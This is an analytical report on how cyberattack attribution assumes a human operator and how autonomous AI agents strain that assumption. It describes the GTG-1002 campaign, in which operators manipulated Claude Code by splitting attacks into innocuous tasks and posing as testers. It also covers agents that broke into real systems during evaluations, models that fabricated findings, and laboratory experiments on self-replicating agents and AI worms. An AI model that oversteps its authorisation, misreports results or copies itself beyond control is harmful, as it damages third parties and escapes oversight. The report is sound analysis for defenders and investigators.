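# The presumption of a human operator behind malicious automated activity

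## What an operator is, and what it would mean to have none

When software breaks into a computer network, empties a bank account or tricks someone into handing over a password, investigators start by assuming that a person or an organisation is behind it. They presume that somebody wrote or bought the program, somebody directed it at the victim, and somebody hopes to gain. For decades this assumption needed little defence, because a program did only what its author had specified in advance. Now that some software works out its own steps, it is no longer clear whether an attack must have a person behind it.

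That software is the AI agent, an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that chooses and carries out many steps towards a goal. A person may type one sentence and leave the agent to work for hours. The model is a file of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file to a powerful enough machine can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access, so they can cut a customer off. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. An agent that runs on such an open-weight model, on a machine its user controls, has no supplier who could switch it off.

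Attribution means establishing who is behind an attack. Investigators may trace it only to the machine that sent the malicious traffic, or further to the person who used the machine or the sponsor who paid that person. Along the way they look for command and control (C2), the channel through which compromised machines receive instructions and return results. Both concepts were developed with human adversaries in mind, and both apply poorly if nobody is giving instructions or waiting for results.

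### The four roles inside "the attacker"

The word "attacker" usually refers to a single party who fills four roles. This party directs the attack, by ordering the steps or at least by setting the goal. It gains money, information or some other advantage. A court, a government or the public may demand that it answer for the attack. It can also stop the attack. A lone fraudster who phones pensioners, for example, fills all four roles.

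Different people can hold these roles, though. A hacker for hire directs an intrusion, but the client benefits from it. A hosting company that rents a server to a gang can end the gang's operation by closing the account, even though it didn't direct the crime and earned only the monthly fee from it. Someone who writes a virus that spreads out of control may have to answer for it in court long after losing the ability to stop it.

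In this report, an operator is a person or group that directs an activity while it runs, or that set its harmful goal. A deployer is whoever started an agent running, whether or not they intended what it did. A criminal who launches an agent against a bank is both. If a company launches an agent to test its own network and the agent gets into someone else's, the company is only a deployer. A beneficiary is whoever gains from the activity. Being able to stop an activity means being able to end it at the source, by closing an account, sending a recall order or switching off the one machine on which everything depends. Defenders who clean infected computers one at a time may end an attack, but they can't stop it in this sense.

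### Six cases

The roles disappear at different points as human involvement shrinks. The last row of the table describes an ownerless population, in which copies of an agent keep running and copying themselves though nobody directs them, funds them or can recall them.

| Case | Who directs the attack | Who benefits | Who is answerable | Who can stop it at the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human at the keyboard | The human, step by step | The human, or a client or sponsor | The human, and whoever gave the order | The human |
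| A human approving key steps | The human at the approval points, the agent in between | The human, or a client or sponsor | The human, and whoever gave the order | The human, and the company that hosts the model, if one does |
| A human who sets a harmful goal and leaves | The human, through the goal alone | The human, if the proceeds ever arrive | The human | The human, if they kept a way to recall the agent; otherwise a host, if there is one |
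| A deployer with a lawful purpose whose agent attacks someone | Nobody | Usually nobody | The deployer | The deployer, on noticing |
| An agent whose operator has abandoned it | Nobody now; the former operator set the goal | Perhaps nobody | The former operator | Whoever hosts the machine or pays for it |
| An ownerless self-copying population | Nobody | No human, or only by accident | Open to dispute | Nobody |

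A person who sets a harmful goal and walks away is still the agent's operator, because the goal is theirs. Someone who leaves an agent to steal card numbers and plans to collect them next month still has an interest in it and perhaps a way back in. The agent is abandoned when that person has neither, for example because they have lost the password, gone to prison or died. It then keeps running for as long as its machine does, which is often until a bill goes unpaid. An ownerless population of agents no longer depends on that machine, because it has spread to others whose owners pay for them without knowing what runs on them.

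The row for the lawful deployer already has real examples. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations while taking security tests. Anthropic later counted four such incidents and added that the tests had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. Another example is from 2026, when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In all these cases the deployer was easy to identify and did not want the attack.

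An ownerless population of agents could begin if a criminal launches an agent and loses control of it, a developer loses control of one during a test, or an abandoned agent starts to copy itself.

### The Morris worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without human help. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one onto the internet. Within a day it had reached thousands of machines, by the usual estimate about a tenth of those then online. Morris had wanted it to spread unnoticed. The program checked whether each machine was already running a copy, but one time in seven it installed itself even if the machine reported one, in case an administrator had faked the report. That ratio was far too high, and copies accumulated until machines became unusable. Morris and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining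 how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that it arrived too late to help.

So nobody directed the worm after its release, gained from it or could stop it at the source. One person, Morris, was still answerable for it, and a jury convicted him in 1990. On the scale, he is closest to the human who sets a goal and leaves, although causing damage was not part of his goal.

Although the worm had most of the marks of an ownerless population, investigators were right to look for a human author. They found one, and his intentions explained how the program behaved, including the one-in-seven rule. The code was also fixed. It had a handful of ways into a machine, and the worm died out as administrators closed them. By contrast, an agent that devises its own way into each machine could look for another hole when one was closed, and much of what it did could not be traced to any author's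 decision.

### GTG-1002

The best-known case of an attack with a human at the approval points is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and named GTG-1002. The main account is Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The operators built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that broke each intrusion into small technical tasks that looked innocent on their own. They also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. The campaign targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group but did not set out its evidence in the report.

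Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Humans chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided what data to take. In one worked example, Claude spends one to four hours finding a weakness and building an attack on it, and a human spends two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the result. In another, Claude works inside a database for two to six hours, and a human then spends five to twenty minutes on review.

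There are good reasons to doubt how autonomous this was. The percentage is Anthropic's own estimate, based on the tempo, volume and pattern of requests, and the report doesn't include the data an outsider would need to recompute it. Anthropic also acknowledges that it sees only the use of Claude, so it can't see what the operators did elsewhere, such as building the framework. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, claiming credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery, so somebody had to check the results. Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which also draws on analyses by AI companies, makes the more modest claim that malicious and state-associated groups generally use AI tools to "assist" in cyber operations.

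The exact percentage of work done by humans matters less than it seems in deciding whether a campaign has an operator. Humans account for only about 4 percent of the time in the two worked examples, if short reviews go with short runs, but in those few minutes they decided to attack and to steal. A campaign could automate 99 percent of its labour and still have an operator in the fullest sense. The operator's role that changed in GTG-1002 was the power to stop the campaign, which Anthropic also had. Over ten days, Anthropic used that power by banning the operators' accounts, which it could not have done if they had run an open-weight model on their own machines.

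### What an ownerless population would need

To keep going without people, a population of agents would need model weights it can copy, computers to run them on, money or a substitute for it, and a way to persist when machines fail or defenders clean them. RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides the problem in much the same way. They concluded that models at the time posed no credible threat of self-replication, though the models could do many of the tasks involved. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which published the tests, found that models were good at obtaining computing power but weak at copying themselves onto it and keeping their access. It also warned that passing every test would not prove that a model could carry out the whole process.

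*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) describes tests in which agents received a single instruction to break into a server and install a working copy of a model and its supporting software. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33 percent of the runs in which it did not refuse the task. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81 percent, against 6 percent for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, but the Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's weights because they have no access to their own. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B passed from one machine to the next across four computers on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the first prompt.

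A single copy, or a chain of three, grows into a population only if each copy makes on average more than one working copy before defenders or accidents remove it. If a copy gets *n* attempts and each succeeds with probability *p*, that average is *n* × *p*, so a copy needs four attempts at 33 percent and seventeen at 6 percent. Air and colleagues measured 6 percent for the larger Qwen model at the third link of the chain, again leaving out refusals. With refusals counted, 421 runs gave six working copies, so a copy would need about seventy attempts. Time is not a great obstacle, since each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, but finding machines is harder. The model needs a server with suitable graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run AI models), and Air and colleagues think that locating enough vulnerable ones would be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. In their experiment, they gave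 the agents the address of a target with one easy weakness and no defences.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm, built at the University of Toronto and partner institutions, that had to find its own way through a network. The researchers released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines into which they had put common security flaws. On average, it gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 61.8 percent of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. Machines with GPUs ran the model for copies on weaker devices. Three of the flaws were made public only after the model's training had ended, and the worm exploited them using the published advisories. The researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding.

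If small models could replicate themselves, they could spread to far more machines than large ones. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, reported for Anthropic on household devices such as Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters (the learned numbers in its weights) got itself or a similar model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that completed the whole sequence, has 744 billion parameters. As Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out, it ran on a separate server throughout. It installed a much smaller model on the eight simulated devices rather than copying itself, and reached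 all eight in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, but they expect such a replicator to spread slowly, with its numbers doubling over days.

Sceptics object most strongly to the models' size. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, likened the test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He argued that sending 100 gigabytes across a company network at every hop would be so noisy that even moderate monitoring would catch it. Air and colleagues answer in part that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models, which helps an agent hide in a data centre but not much in an ordinary office. So far, only models large enough to be conspicuous can copy themselves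 reliably.

Money and persistence remain the least tested of the four needs. In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the machines, and no agent had to earn money to keep running. Guan and colleagues argue that a worm can do without money by stealing computing power, and their results support this on an undefended network. Nobody has shown a population surviving for weeks while people try to remove it.

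The agents in these experiments copied themselves because someone told them to. According to Air and colleagues, AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts, although the success rate it measured on replication tasks rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. This is reassuring about agents replicating on their own, but less so about people launching an agent and losing control of it. In the chain across three continents, every copy passed the original prompt on to the next, so the instruction can outlast the person who wrote it. Air and colleagues describe the possible result as a growing population of agents "that no one owns and no one can easily shut down".

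No such population has been publicly confirmed outside a laboratory. As of May 2026, O'Reilly knew of no case of anyone replicating a locally run model in the wild. In October, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) listed AI agents breaking into systems and breaking out of test environments as events that had occurred, and full escape as still hypothetical. At the end of that month, *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) still treated self-replicating models as a future development. The absence of a confirmed case would be stronger evidence that none exists if investigators routinely considered the possibility. If they assume there is an operator, they could have recorded an ownerless population as something else, though nothing published so far suggests that they have.

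### A rule about the burden of proof

The presumption of an operator is the default assumption that malicious automated activity has an operator until strong evidence shows otherwise. An investigator who thinks a criminal gang ran an intrusion may proceed on ordinary evidence, but one who thinks nobody ran it bears the burden of proof and must produce evidence that a hidden operator would not explain equally well. Investigators can hold this presumption while granting that activity without an operator is possible, just as a court can presume innocence without asserting that most defendants did nothing.

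The strength of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Suppose an intrusion goes on day and night at machine speed, with no sign of anyone typing. It would leave these same traces whether it had no operator or a human had set its goal and left. GTG-1002 must have looked like this for hours at a stretch. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to one, and the burden of proof does not shift.

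People often confuse the presumption with the claim that some human is always answerable. Somebody trained the model, somebody published its weights or connected it to tools, and somebody started the first copy. One can accept that some human is answerable in all six cases, including the ownerless population, and still deny that anybody is directing what happens. Evidence can defeat the presumption, but it cannot defeat the claim about answerability in the same way, because who ought to bear the consequences is a question for law and ethics.

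An investigator may reason that somebody must be responsible, and that somebody must therefore be giving orders, and so look for a C2 server, a motive and a payee when the only person involved is an engineer who started a test. The investigator will then probably misfile the event, recording it under a category that leads to the wrong questions and the wrong response.

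## Why attribution methods expect a human adversary

An investigator who looks for a motive and for whoever received the money is usually following established practice. Security analysts have a standard method for recording intrusions, a well-developed account of how attribution works, and a common data format for exchanging the results. In all three, the culprit is a person or an organisation with a purpose. The exact wording determines where, if anywhere, an analyst could record an agent that has no owner.

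### The Diamond Model

*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) divides an intrusion into events, each a single step such as sending an infected email or copying out a file. Every event is drawn as a diamond with four corners: an adversary, a capability (the tools and techniques), infrastructure (the servers, addresses and accounts that carry the attack) and a victim. The analyst assigns a degree of confidence to each corner and uses what is known about one to investigate the next. In the paper's worked example, a victim finds malware containing the name of a command-and-control (C2) domain, which leads to an internet address. The analyst then uses firewall logs to find other machines that have contacted the address, and its registration details to identify the adversary.

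The method rests on seven axioms. The first is that "for every intrusion event there exists an adversary" taking a step towards an intended goal. The second is that adversaries, who include insiders, outsiders, individuals, groups and organisations, attack computers "to further their intent and satisfy their needs". The sixth is that adversary and victim always have a relationship, however distant. Caltagirone and colleagues trace this relationship to the adversary's social and political needs, such as income or standing among other hackers. They also distinguish the customer, who stands to benefit, from the operator, which means only the "person(s) conducting the intrusion activity".

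Three of the Diamond Model's four corners would suit an ownerless population of agents well. Such a population has victims, its capability is an agent with weights and tools, and its infrastructure is the machines that earlier copies have taken over. Caltagirone and colleagues also allow for a victim's machine becoming infrastructure in the next event, which is what happens when an agent copies itself onto that machine.

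The adversary corner is harder to fill because analysts rarely know the adversary when they discover an event. Caltagirone and colleagues expect analysts to leave it blank at first, but they treat the blank as a gap in knowledge that the analyst should keep working to close. An intrusion with no adversary therefore looks the same on file as one whose adversary hasn't been found yet. The confidence value doesn't distinguish the two, because it measures how sure the analyst is of the adversary named, not whether one should be named at all.

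An analyst could list the agent itself as the adversary. Caltagirone and colleagues define "adversary" broadly enough to allow this, make the distinction between operator and customer optional, and invite others to extend the model. But some of their assumptions about adversaries are doubtful for an agent. They expect adversaries to keep to familiar habits because people like what they know, and they recommend countermeasures that target an adversary's motives. In the Berferd case, which they cite, the hackers continued despite technical defences and attempts at public shaming, until a phone call to their mothers stopped them.

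### How, what, who and why

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) believe that no checklist or calculation can settle who was behind an attack, and they warn that the Diamond Model's mathematics may seem more precise than it is. They sort an investigator's questions into three levels. At the tactical level, technical staff use code and logs to work out how the intruders got in. At the operational level, analysts combine those findings with other intelligence to establish what the attack was and what kind of attacker could have carried it out. At the strategic level, senior analysts and officials ask who is responsible and why. Investigators are usually less certain at the higher levels, because logs can show how an intruder got in but seldom reveal a motive.

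Investigators could answer most of the tactical and operational questions about an ownerless agent, but at the strategic level they would be looking for a responsible organisation or government that doesn't exist. Rid and Buchanan describe identifying one as the ultimate goal of attribution, and they treat individuals mainly as links to it.

Rid and Buchanan warn against simply assuming that an attack had a sponsor. They imagine Saudi investigators who discover that a few local Shia activists attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco. The investigators might be tempted to assume that Iran ordered the attack, even if the evidence didn't fully support it. Investigators who trace an intrusion to an AI company's test could make the same mistake by assuming that the company, or its government, wanted the intrusion.

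Many investigations never reach the strategic level. Rid and Buchanan point out that organisations often ignore a breach that has done no obvious damage, or investigate only part of it. Organisations might respond the same way to an ownerless agent that took only some computing power.

### Threat actors in STIX

STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a machine-readable format that security companies and governments use to exchange reports. *STIX v2.1* (2025), published by OASIS Open, the standards body that maintains the format, defines threat actors as "actual individuals, groups, or organizations believed to be operating with malicious intent". Optional fields record an actor's goals, skill, resources and motives, including personal motives such as a salary. The definition excludes a population of agents with no owner. It also excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which deployed the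 agents that broke into other organisations' systems, because neither company had malicious intent.

STIX also has the intrusion set, which groups behaviour and resources that share features. Analysts may add new activity to an intrusion set "even if the Threat Actors behind the attack are not known". However, OASIS Open defines an intrusion set as activity "believed to be orchestrated by a single organization", so an analyst who uses the category is claiming that an organisation exists, even without naming it. If an agent kept running after its operator died, its activity would keep the intrusion set current and sustain the belief that a functioning organisation was behind it.

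The closest fit for an agent is the malware entry, which doesn't require an author. But OASIS Open classifies malware as an attack technique, so an agent entered there would look like a tool whose user hadn't been identified. STIX lets analysts add extensions and define their own relationships between entries, so they could already create a category for activity without an operator. It would be of little use, though, until the recipients of their reports agreed on what it meant.

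### Traces of a person at work

Analysts identify the adversary from traces that people leave when they work. Rid and Buchanan describe most of these traces, and several would mean something different if an agent had left them.

Working hours are a common clue. In 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking, partly on the evidence of their schedule. They had set their command infrastructure to check for instructions only during business hours in Shanghai, with a break for lunch. Rid and Buchanan consider such patterns easy to fake, although investigators often use them to support a theory they already hold. An agent has no working day, but its activity may still follow one. In a campaign like GTG-1002, the approvals would come when the human approver was awake. An ownerless population of agents on hijacked office computers would stop running whenever staff switched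 the machines off. Its activity would then match the victims' working hours, and an analyst might infer an operator in their time zone.

Language can mislead in a similar way. The security company Kaspersky linked a spying program called Careto to Spanish speakers because the developers' machines had Spanish settings and the code contained slang that a foreigner would be unlikely to use. A language model can write slang in many languages on request, so false clues of this kind are easy to plant. If copies pass on their original prompt, as they did in Air and colleagues' chain, a population's files could also preserve the language of a person who lost control of the copies long ago.

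People also give themselves away by mistake. The man behind the drug market Silk Road advertised it under the same username he later used to ask for technical help, in a post that included an email address with his real name. A leader of the hacking collective Anonymous once forgot to turn on the service that hid his internet address. Both were arrested. An ownerless population has no old email account or home connection to expose, but the person who launched the first copy does, so these mistakes are still worth looking for.

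Typing errors are a weaker clue. Frequent typos in common commands suggest an unskilled intruder. Rid and Buchanan expect experienced, bureaucratic organisations to make fewer mistakes than lone activists. But language models rarely mistype commands, so an agent launched by an amateur could pass for a professional team. The agent is more likely to make errors like those in GTG-1002, where Claude claimed to have credentials that did not work.

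Hackers reuse servers and code to save effort, and analysts use the overlaps to connect one operation with another. This works well when the code is rare. Researchers linked the spying program Duqu to Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, because the two shared code that was not widely available. But if two strangers build agents on the same open-weight model and public tools, the agents may behave alike, and analysts may wrongly connect them. Caltagirone and colleagues warn that one unrelated event in a group can lead analysts to add others, since they use it to decide what else belongs. Analysts might also record copies of one agent as several groups if the copies found a different way into each network.

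Attribution methods treat the choice of target as evidence of what the attacker wants. Stolen card numbers suggest criminals, and stolen military plans suggest an intelligence agency. An AI agent looking for computers to run on would choose machines with powerful GPUs. Many of these belong to AI companies and universities, which a foreign spy might also target. Rid and Buchanan also suggest that repeated attacks on a target that has already been breached may point to a large organisation with confused lines of command. Uncoordinated copies of an AI agent would produce the same pattern.

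Analysts can also take restraint as a sign of human control. Richard Clarke, a former US cybersecurity official, thought Stuxnet felt like something governed by Washington lawyers because it checked that it had the right target before doing damage. A model trained to avoid unnecessary harm might make similar checks without a lawyer reviewing the operation.

### VoidLink

Analysts also judge an attacker by the quality of the software, which can badly mislead them. In December 2025, researchers at the security company Check Point began to study VoidLink, a framework for attacking Linux systems. It had its own C2 system, ways of hiding deep in the operating system and more than 30 add-ons for use after a break-in. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026), the researchers at first mistakenly judged it to be the work of several people over many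 months.

The developer then left a directory open on a server, and the files in it at first seemed to support that judgement. They included plans for three development teams, each with its own programming language, and a schedule of more than 30 weeks. But Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) reports that the earliest plan dated from 27 November 2025, and that a test file from 4 December, a week later, recorded a working program of more than 88,000 lines. The researchers had also watched VoidLink gain new functions much faster than the schedule allowed.

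The researchers concluded that an AI model had written both the plan and nearly all the code, probably under one person's direction. The teams described in the plan seem not to have existed. When the researchers gave the plans to TRAE, the AI programming tool the developer had used, it began to produce code similar to VoidLink's. The files wrongly suggested that an organisation was involved, but the developer apparently used the plan to guide the model, not to deceive investigators.

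Good code is therefore weak evidence of a large organisation, but some other signs of resources are still useful. Rid and Buchanan argued that few governments could have built Stuxnet, partly because its makers needed detailed knowledge of Iran's centrifuges and probably had to test the program on real ones. A language model reduces the programming work, but anyone building a similar program would probably still need centrifuges to test it on.

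VoidLink still had a human behind it, so the case does not support the idea of an attack without one. It also concerns who built the malware, which may be a different question from who used it. The way the correction came about should worry investigators, because Check Point's researchers say they almost never see inside a developer's working environment, and without the open directory their first judgement might have stood.

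### The case for the presumption

Past cases support the presumption of a human operator. People have been behind decades of computer crime and espionage, while nobody has publicly confirmed a population of agents without an owner. Investigators traced even the Morris worm to its author.

Investigators have also found people in cases that looked hopeless, where they would have stopped looking if they had concluded early that nobody was there. In 1998 intruders were stealing files from the Pentagon, NASA and American universities in a campaign known as Moonlight Maze, and the evidence at first overwhelmed the FBI. Military analysts added intercepted communications, human sources and old aerial images of suspect buildings, which they checked for new communications equipment. They eventually attributed the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable confidence. In 2014 a researcher at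 the security company CrowdStrike started with the nickname "cpyy", which had appeared in a series of breaches. Registration data led him to a real person and then to an online photo album. He used the buildings and military hats in a folder called "office" to identify the headquarters of a Chinese army unit in Shanghai.

Investigating unlikely explanations also takes time, and Rid and Buchanan name time and skilled staff among the main limits on attribution. The possible errors also have different consequences. If investigators wrongly decide that an attack has no operator, the real operator keeps the proceeds and can attack again. Governments accused of hacking would also welcome the excuse that an AI did it and nobody was in charge.

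A human operator is also the simpler explanation. Caltagirone and colleagues suggest preferring explanations that require analysts to assume fewer events for which they have no evidence. To attribute an intrusion to an ownerless population of agents, an analyst may have to assume that an agent escaped or lost its operator, found suitable machines, copied itself to them and survived attempts to remove it. The analyst can attribute the same intrusion to a criminal gang without assuming any of these events.

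I would not lean too heavily on the record of success, however.

Published attribution successes are all cases in which there was somebody to find. Rid and Buchanan note that the most convincing published evidence generally came from an operator's mistake or carelessness. Unsolved cases are missing from the record, and any cases involving an ownerless population would be among them. The record also comes mostly from software that could not choose its own steps, so it is a weaker guide to agents. Neither point is evidence that an ownerless population exists. Unlikely explanations take time and effort to pursue, which is a good reason to investigate them last but not to exclude them.

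### Clusters without a culprit

Analysts can already avoid naming a culprit too soon by grouping related intrusions under a neutral label and tracking them for years without saying who is behind them. The security company Mandiant labels such clusters "UNC", for uncategorised, and Microsoft gives them temporary names that begin with "Storm". Companies group intrusions differently, so one may see a single large campaign where another sees several small ones.

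Defenders can protect victims without knowing who owns a cluster, by blocking its servers and repairing the weaknesses it exploits. In 2013 Kaspersky published reports on two spying campaigns, Miniduke and Icefog, without naming a suspect or even a country, and both campaigns disappeared anyway. Defenders could treat a population with no owner the same way, at least until it found new ways in.

But analysts who give a cluster a neutral label are usually only postponing the question of who is responsible, and they still assume that someone is. If the cluster remains unattributed for five years, they are likely to conclude that its operator is unusually disciplined. They would need a separate label, or at least a note on the file, to record that there may be no operator at all.

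### The hypothesis nobody lists

The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name Cromwell's rule to the advice never to assign a probability of zero to anything that is logically possible. He took it from Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". The reason is arithmetical. To update a belief, one multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence:

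posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Enough evidence can make a hypothesis probable even if its prior odds are one in a million, but if they are zero, no evidence can raise them.

The presumption of an operator is consistent with this rule because strong evidence can defeat it, but the Diamond Model's first axiom, taken literally, is not. If the axiom is defended as a definition, so that an event without an adversary isn't an intrusion, an analyst who suspects that nobody was behind an attack would have to drop the case or pass it to whoever handles software faults.

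Investigators can also rule out a hypothesis by accident, by leaving it off their list. Caltagirone and colleagues recommend Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method devised by CIA veteran Richards Heuer. The analyst writes the hypotheses along the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item fits each hypothesis. The aim is to eliminate hypotheses, so the analyst favours the one with the least evidence against it. An item that fits every hypothesis doesn't affect the ranking.

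If several universities and software companies found the same agent on their GPU servers, much of the attribution would depend on the list.

| Evidence | Criminal gang | State agency | Ownerless population | Person who launched the agent and left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent works day and night | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| After three months, nobody has demanded money or sold access | Does not fit | Fits | Fits | Fits |
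| The agent ignores unpublished research that it could copy | Fits | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| Copies break into machines that other copies already hold | Does not fit | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Items that do not fit | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An analyst who lists only the gang and the state agency will choose the state agency, because one item counts against it and two count against the gang. The ignored research doesn't fit, but the analyst can explain it away by supposing that the spies are waiting for something better. Filling in the cells more carefully would not change the result, because the method ranks only the hypotheses on the list. More evidence could make matters worse, since anything a gang would be unlikely to do makes the state agency seem the better explanation.

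When the analyst adds an ownerless population to the hypotheses, a state agency is no longer the leading explanation. If the analyst also adds an absent operator, the two new hypotheses tie, and the analyst can see that the evidence does not show whether anybody is still behind the agent. The useful next step is to look for evidence that would distinguish the two, such as a sign that someone has come back to collect.

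A score of zero doesn't make the ownerless hypothesis probable, because the table leaves out how likely each hypothesis was at the start. An agent with unknown goals could also do almost anything without contradicting the hypothesis, so the analyst has to state it in a form that evidence could prove wrong. It might specify that the copies run only on stolen machines and that no one pays for any part of the operation or sends the agents instructions. A single server that a customer is still paying to rent would then count against it.

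## Looking for a motive and a beneficiary

A rented server suggests that somebody is paying for it, and investigators expect whoever pays to want something in return, so they ask who gains. Cicero credits this question, *cui bono*, to the Roman judge Lucius Cassius. Detectives have long relied on it because people who commit fraud usually do it for money and eventually collect it.

### From the gain to the culprit

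Spelled out, the reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Somebody gains from the activity.
2. The activity took place in order to produce that gain.
3. Whoever wanted the gain directed the activity or set its harmful goal.
4. So whoever gains is the operator, or can lead investigators to the operator.

Investigators know that whoever benefits from an attack may not be responsible for it. A company may win customers after a rival's data breach without having been involved. They therefore treat a beneficiary as a suspect and look for a further link, such as a payment or a message sent before the attack.

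AI agents make the third premise less reliable. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that a company instructs to reduce cancellations. The agent discovers that guilt-laden messages persuade customers to stay, and it escalates until it is harassing them. The company deployed the agent and gained revenue, as it wanted to, but nobody there chose harassment. An investigator who concluded from the extra revenue that the company had planned the harassment would be wrong.

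The first premise fails if the gain goes back into the activity. Suppose copies of an agent take over servers and use them only to run more copies. The population of copies gains computing power, but no human is better off. The population is a beneficiary in a loose sense, but identifying it doesn't help find an operator, because it is just the software running on the stolen machines.

A population of AI agents could even seem to be after more machines without anyone having given it that goal. Suppose each copy passes its notes on to the next, along with the original prompt, so that copies come to differ. Those whose notes led them to acquire more machines would leave more descendants. After enough generations, most surviving copies would be good at acquiring machines, much as bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic without anyone intending it. Nobody has reported this happening among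 AI agents in the wild. But an analyst who saw such a population accumulate servers month after month would probably conclude that somebody was stockpiling them for a purpose.

### Motives in the VERIS vocabulary

Security teams often have to enter a motive on a form. Many use the categories in VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* uses the same categories. Verizon, the telecommunications company, compiles the report every year from the records of almost a hundred contributors. The report explains the term "threat actor" with the question "Who is behind the event?"

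The analyst first classifies the actor as external, internal or a business partner of the victim. VERIS's *Actor Variables* (2014), which covers version 1.3 of the vocabulary, lists 14 varieties of external actor. Nine are kinds of people or groups, such as organised criminals, activists, competitors and former employees. Two more are for governments and the groups they sponsor. The other three are "force majeure", "unknown" and "other". According to the VERIS project's software repository, the later version 1.3.2 mainly added or changed a few categories, so some entries may now differ.

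The analyst also chooses one or more of 11 motives. None of them describes an agent pursuing a high test score or acquiring computing power for copies of itself. A high test score seems to be roughly what OpenAI's agents were pursuing when they broke into Hugging Face.

| VERIS motive | Agent pursuing a test score | Agent acquiring computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Financial or personal gain | Does not fit, since nobody is paid | Fits in part, since computing power is worth money, but no person gains |
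| Espionage or competitive advantage | Misleading, though tempting if the agent copied confidential files | Misleading, though tempting if the servers belong to a laboratory |
| Convenience | The closest fit, if the agent broke in to avoid doing the task properly | Fits in part |
| Secondary (to aid a different attack) | Fits if the victim was a stepping stone | Fits if the agent attacks others from the new machines |
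| Fun, fear, grudge or ideology | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Not applicable (unintentional action) | Describes the deployer, but not the agent's own steps | Describes the deployer, if there is one |
| Unknown | Hides what the analyst knows | Hides what the analyst knows |
| Other | Accurate but uninformative | Accurate but uninformative |

"Unknown" is the natural choice while an investigation continues. Once the analyst has good evidence that no person had a motive, it wrongly groups the case with unsolved crimes, as a blank adversary corner does in the Diamond Model. That category may already be large, since Verizon charts actors for 22,345 breaches but motives for only 18,175, so nearly one breach in five appears to have no recorded motive.

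"Unintentional" works better for a deployer with a lawful purpose. If a company's test agent breaks into another organisation, an analyst can record the company as an external actor whose action was unintentional. But this would put a deliberate, many-step intrusion in the same class as an email sent to the wrong address. The label would fit even less well for an ownerless population, which has no deployer whose intentions still matter.

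VERIS's *Threat Actors* (2014) tells analysts not to record as an actor anyone whose only role was a contributory error, such as an employee who misconfigures a program that somebody else then breaks into. An AI company that left a gap in its test environment could claim to be in that employee's position, with its agent as the intruder. But VERIS has no category for the agent, so an analyst who accepted the claim would have no actor to record.

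The vocabulary allows for events with nobody behind them, provided that nature caused them. Verizon counts acts of God, "Mother Nature" and random chance as external actors. In an earlier edition, it used "force majeure" for a fire, a hurricane and a tornado that scattered paper records. An ownerless population is like a hurricane in that nobody can question or arrest it. But unlike a hurricane, it can look for another way in when defenders block the first, and an analyst who chose this category would leave out the information defenders most need. Until VERIS has a suitable entry, the best option is probably "other" for both actor and motive, with an explanation in the notes.

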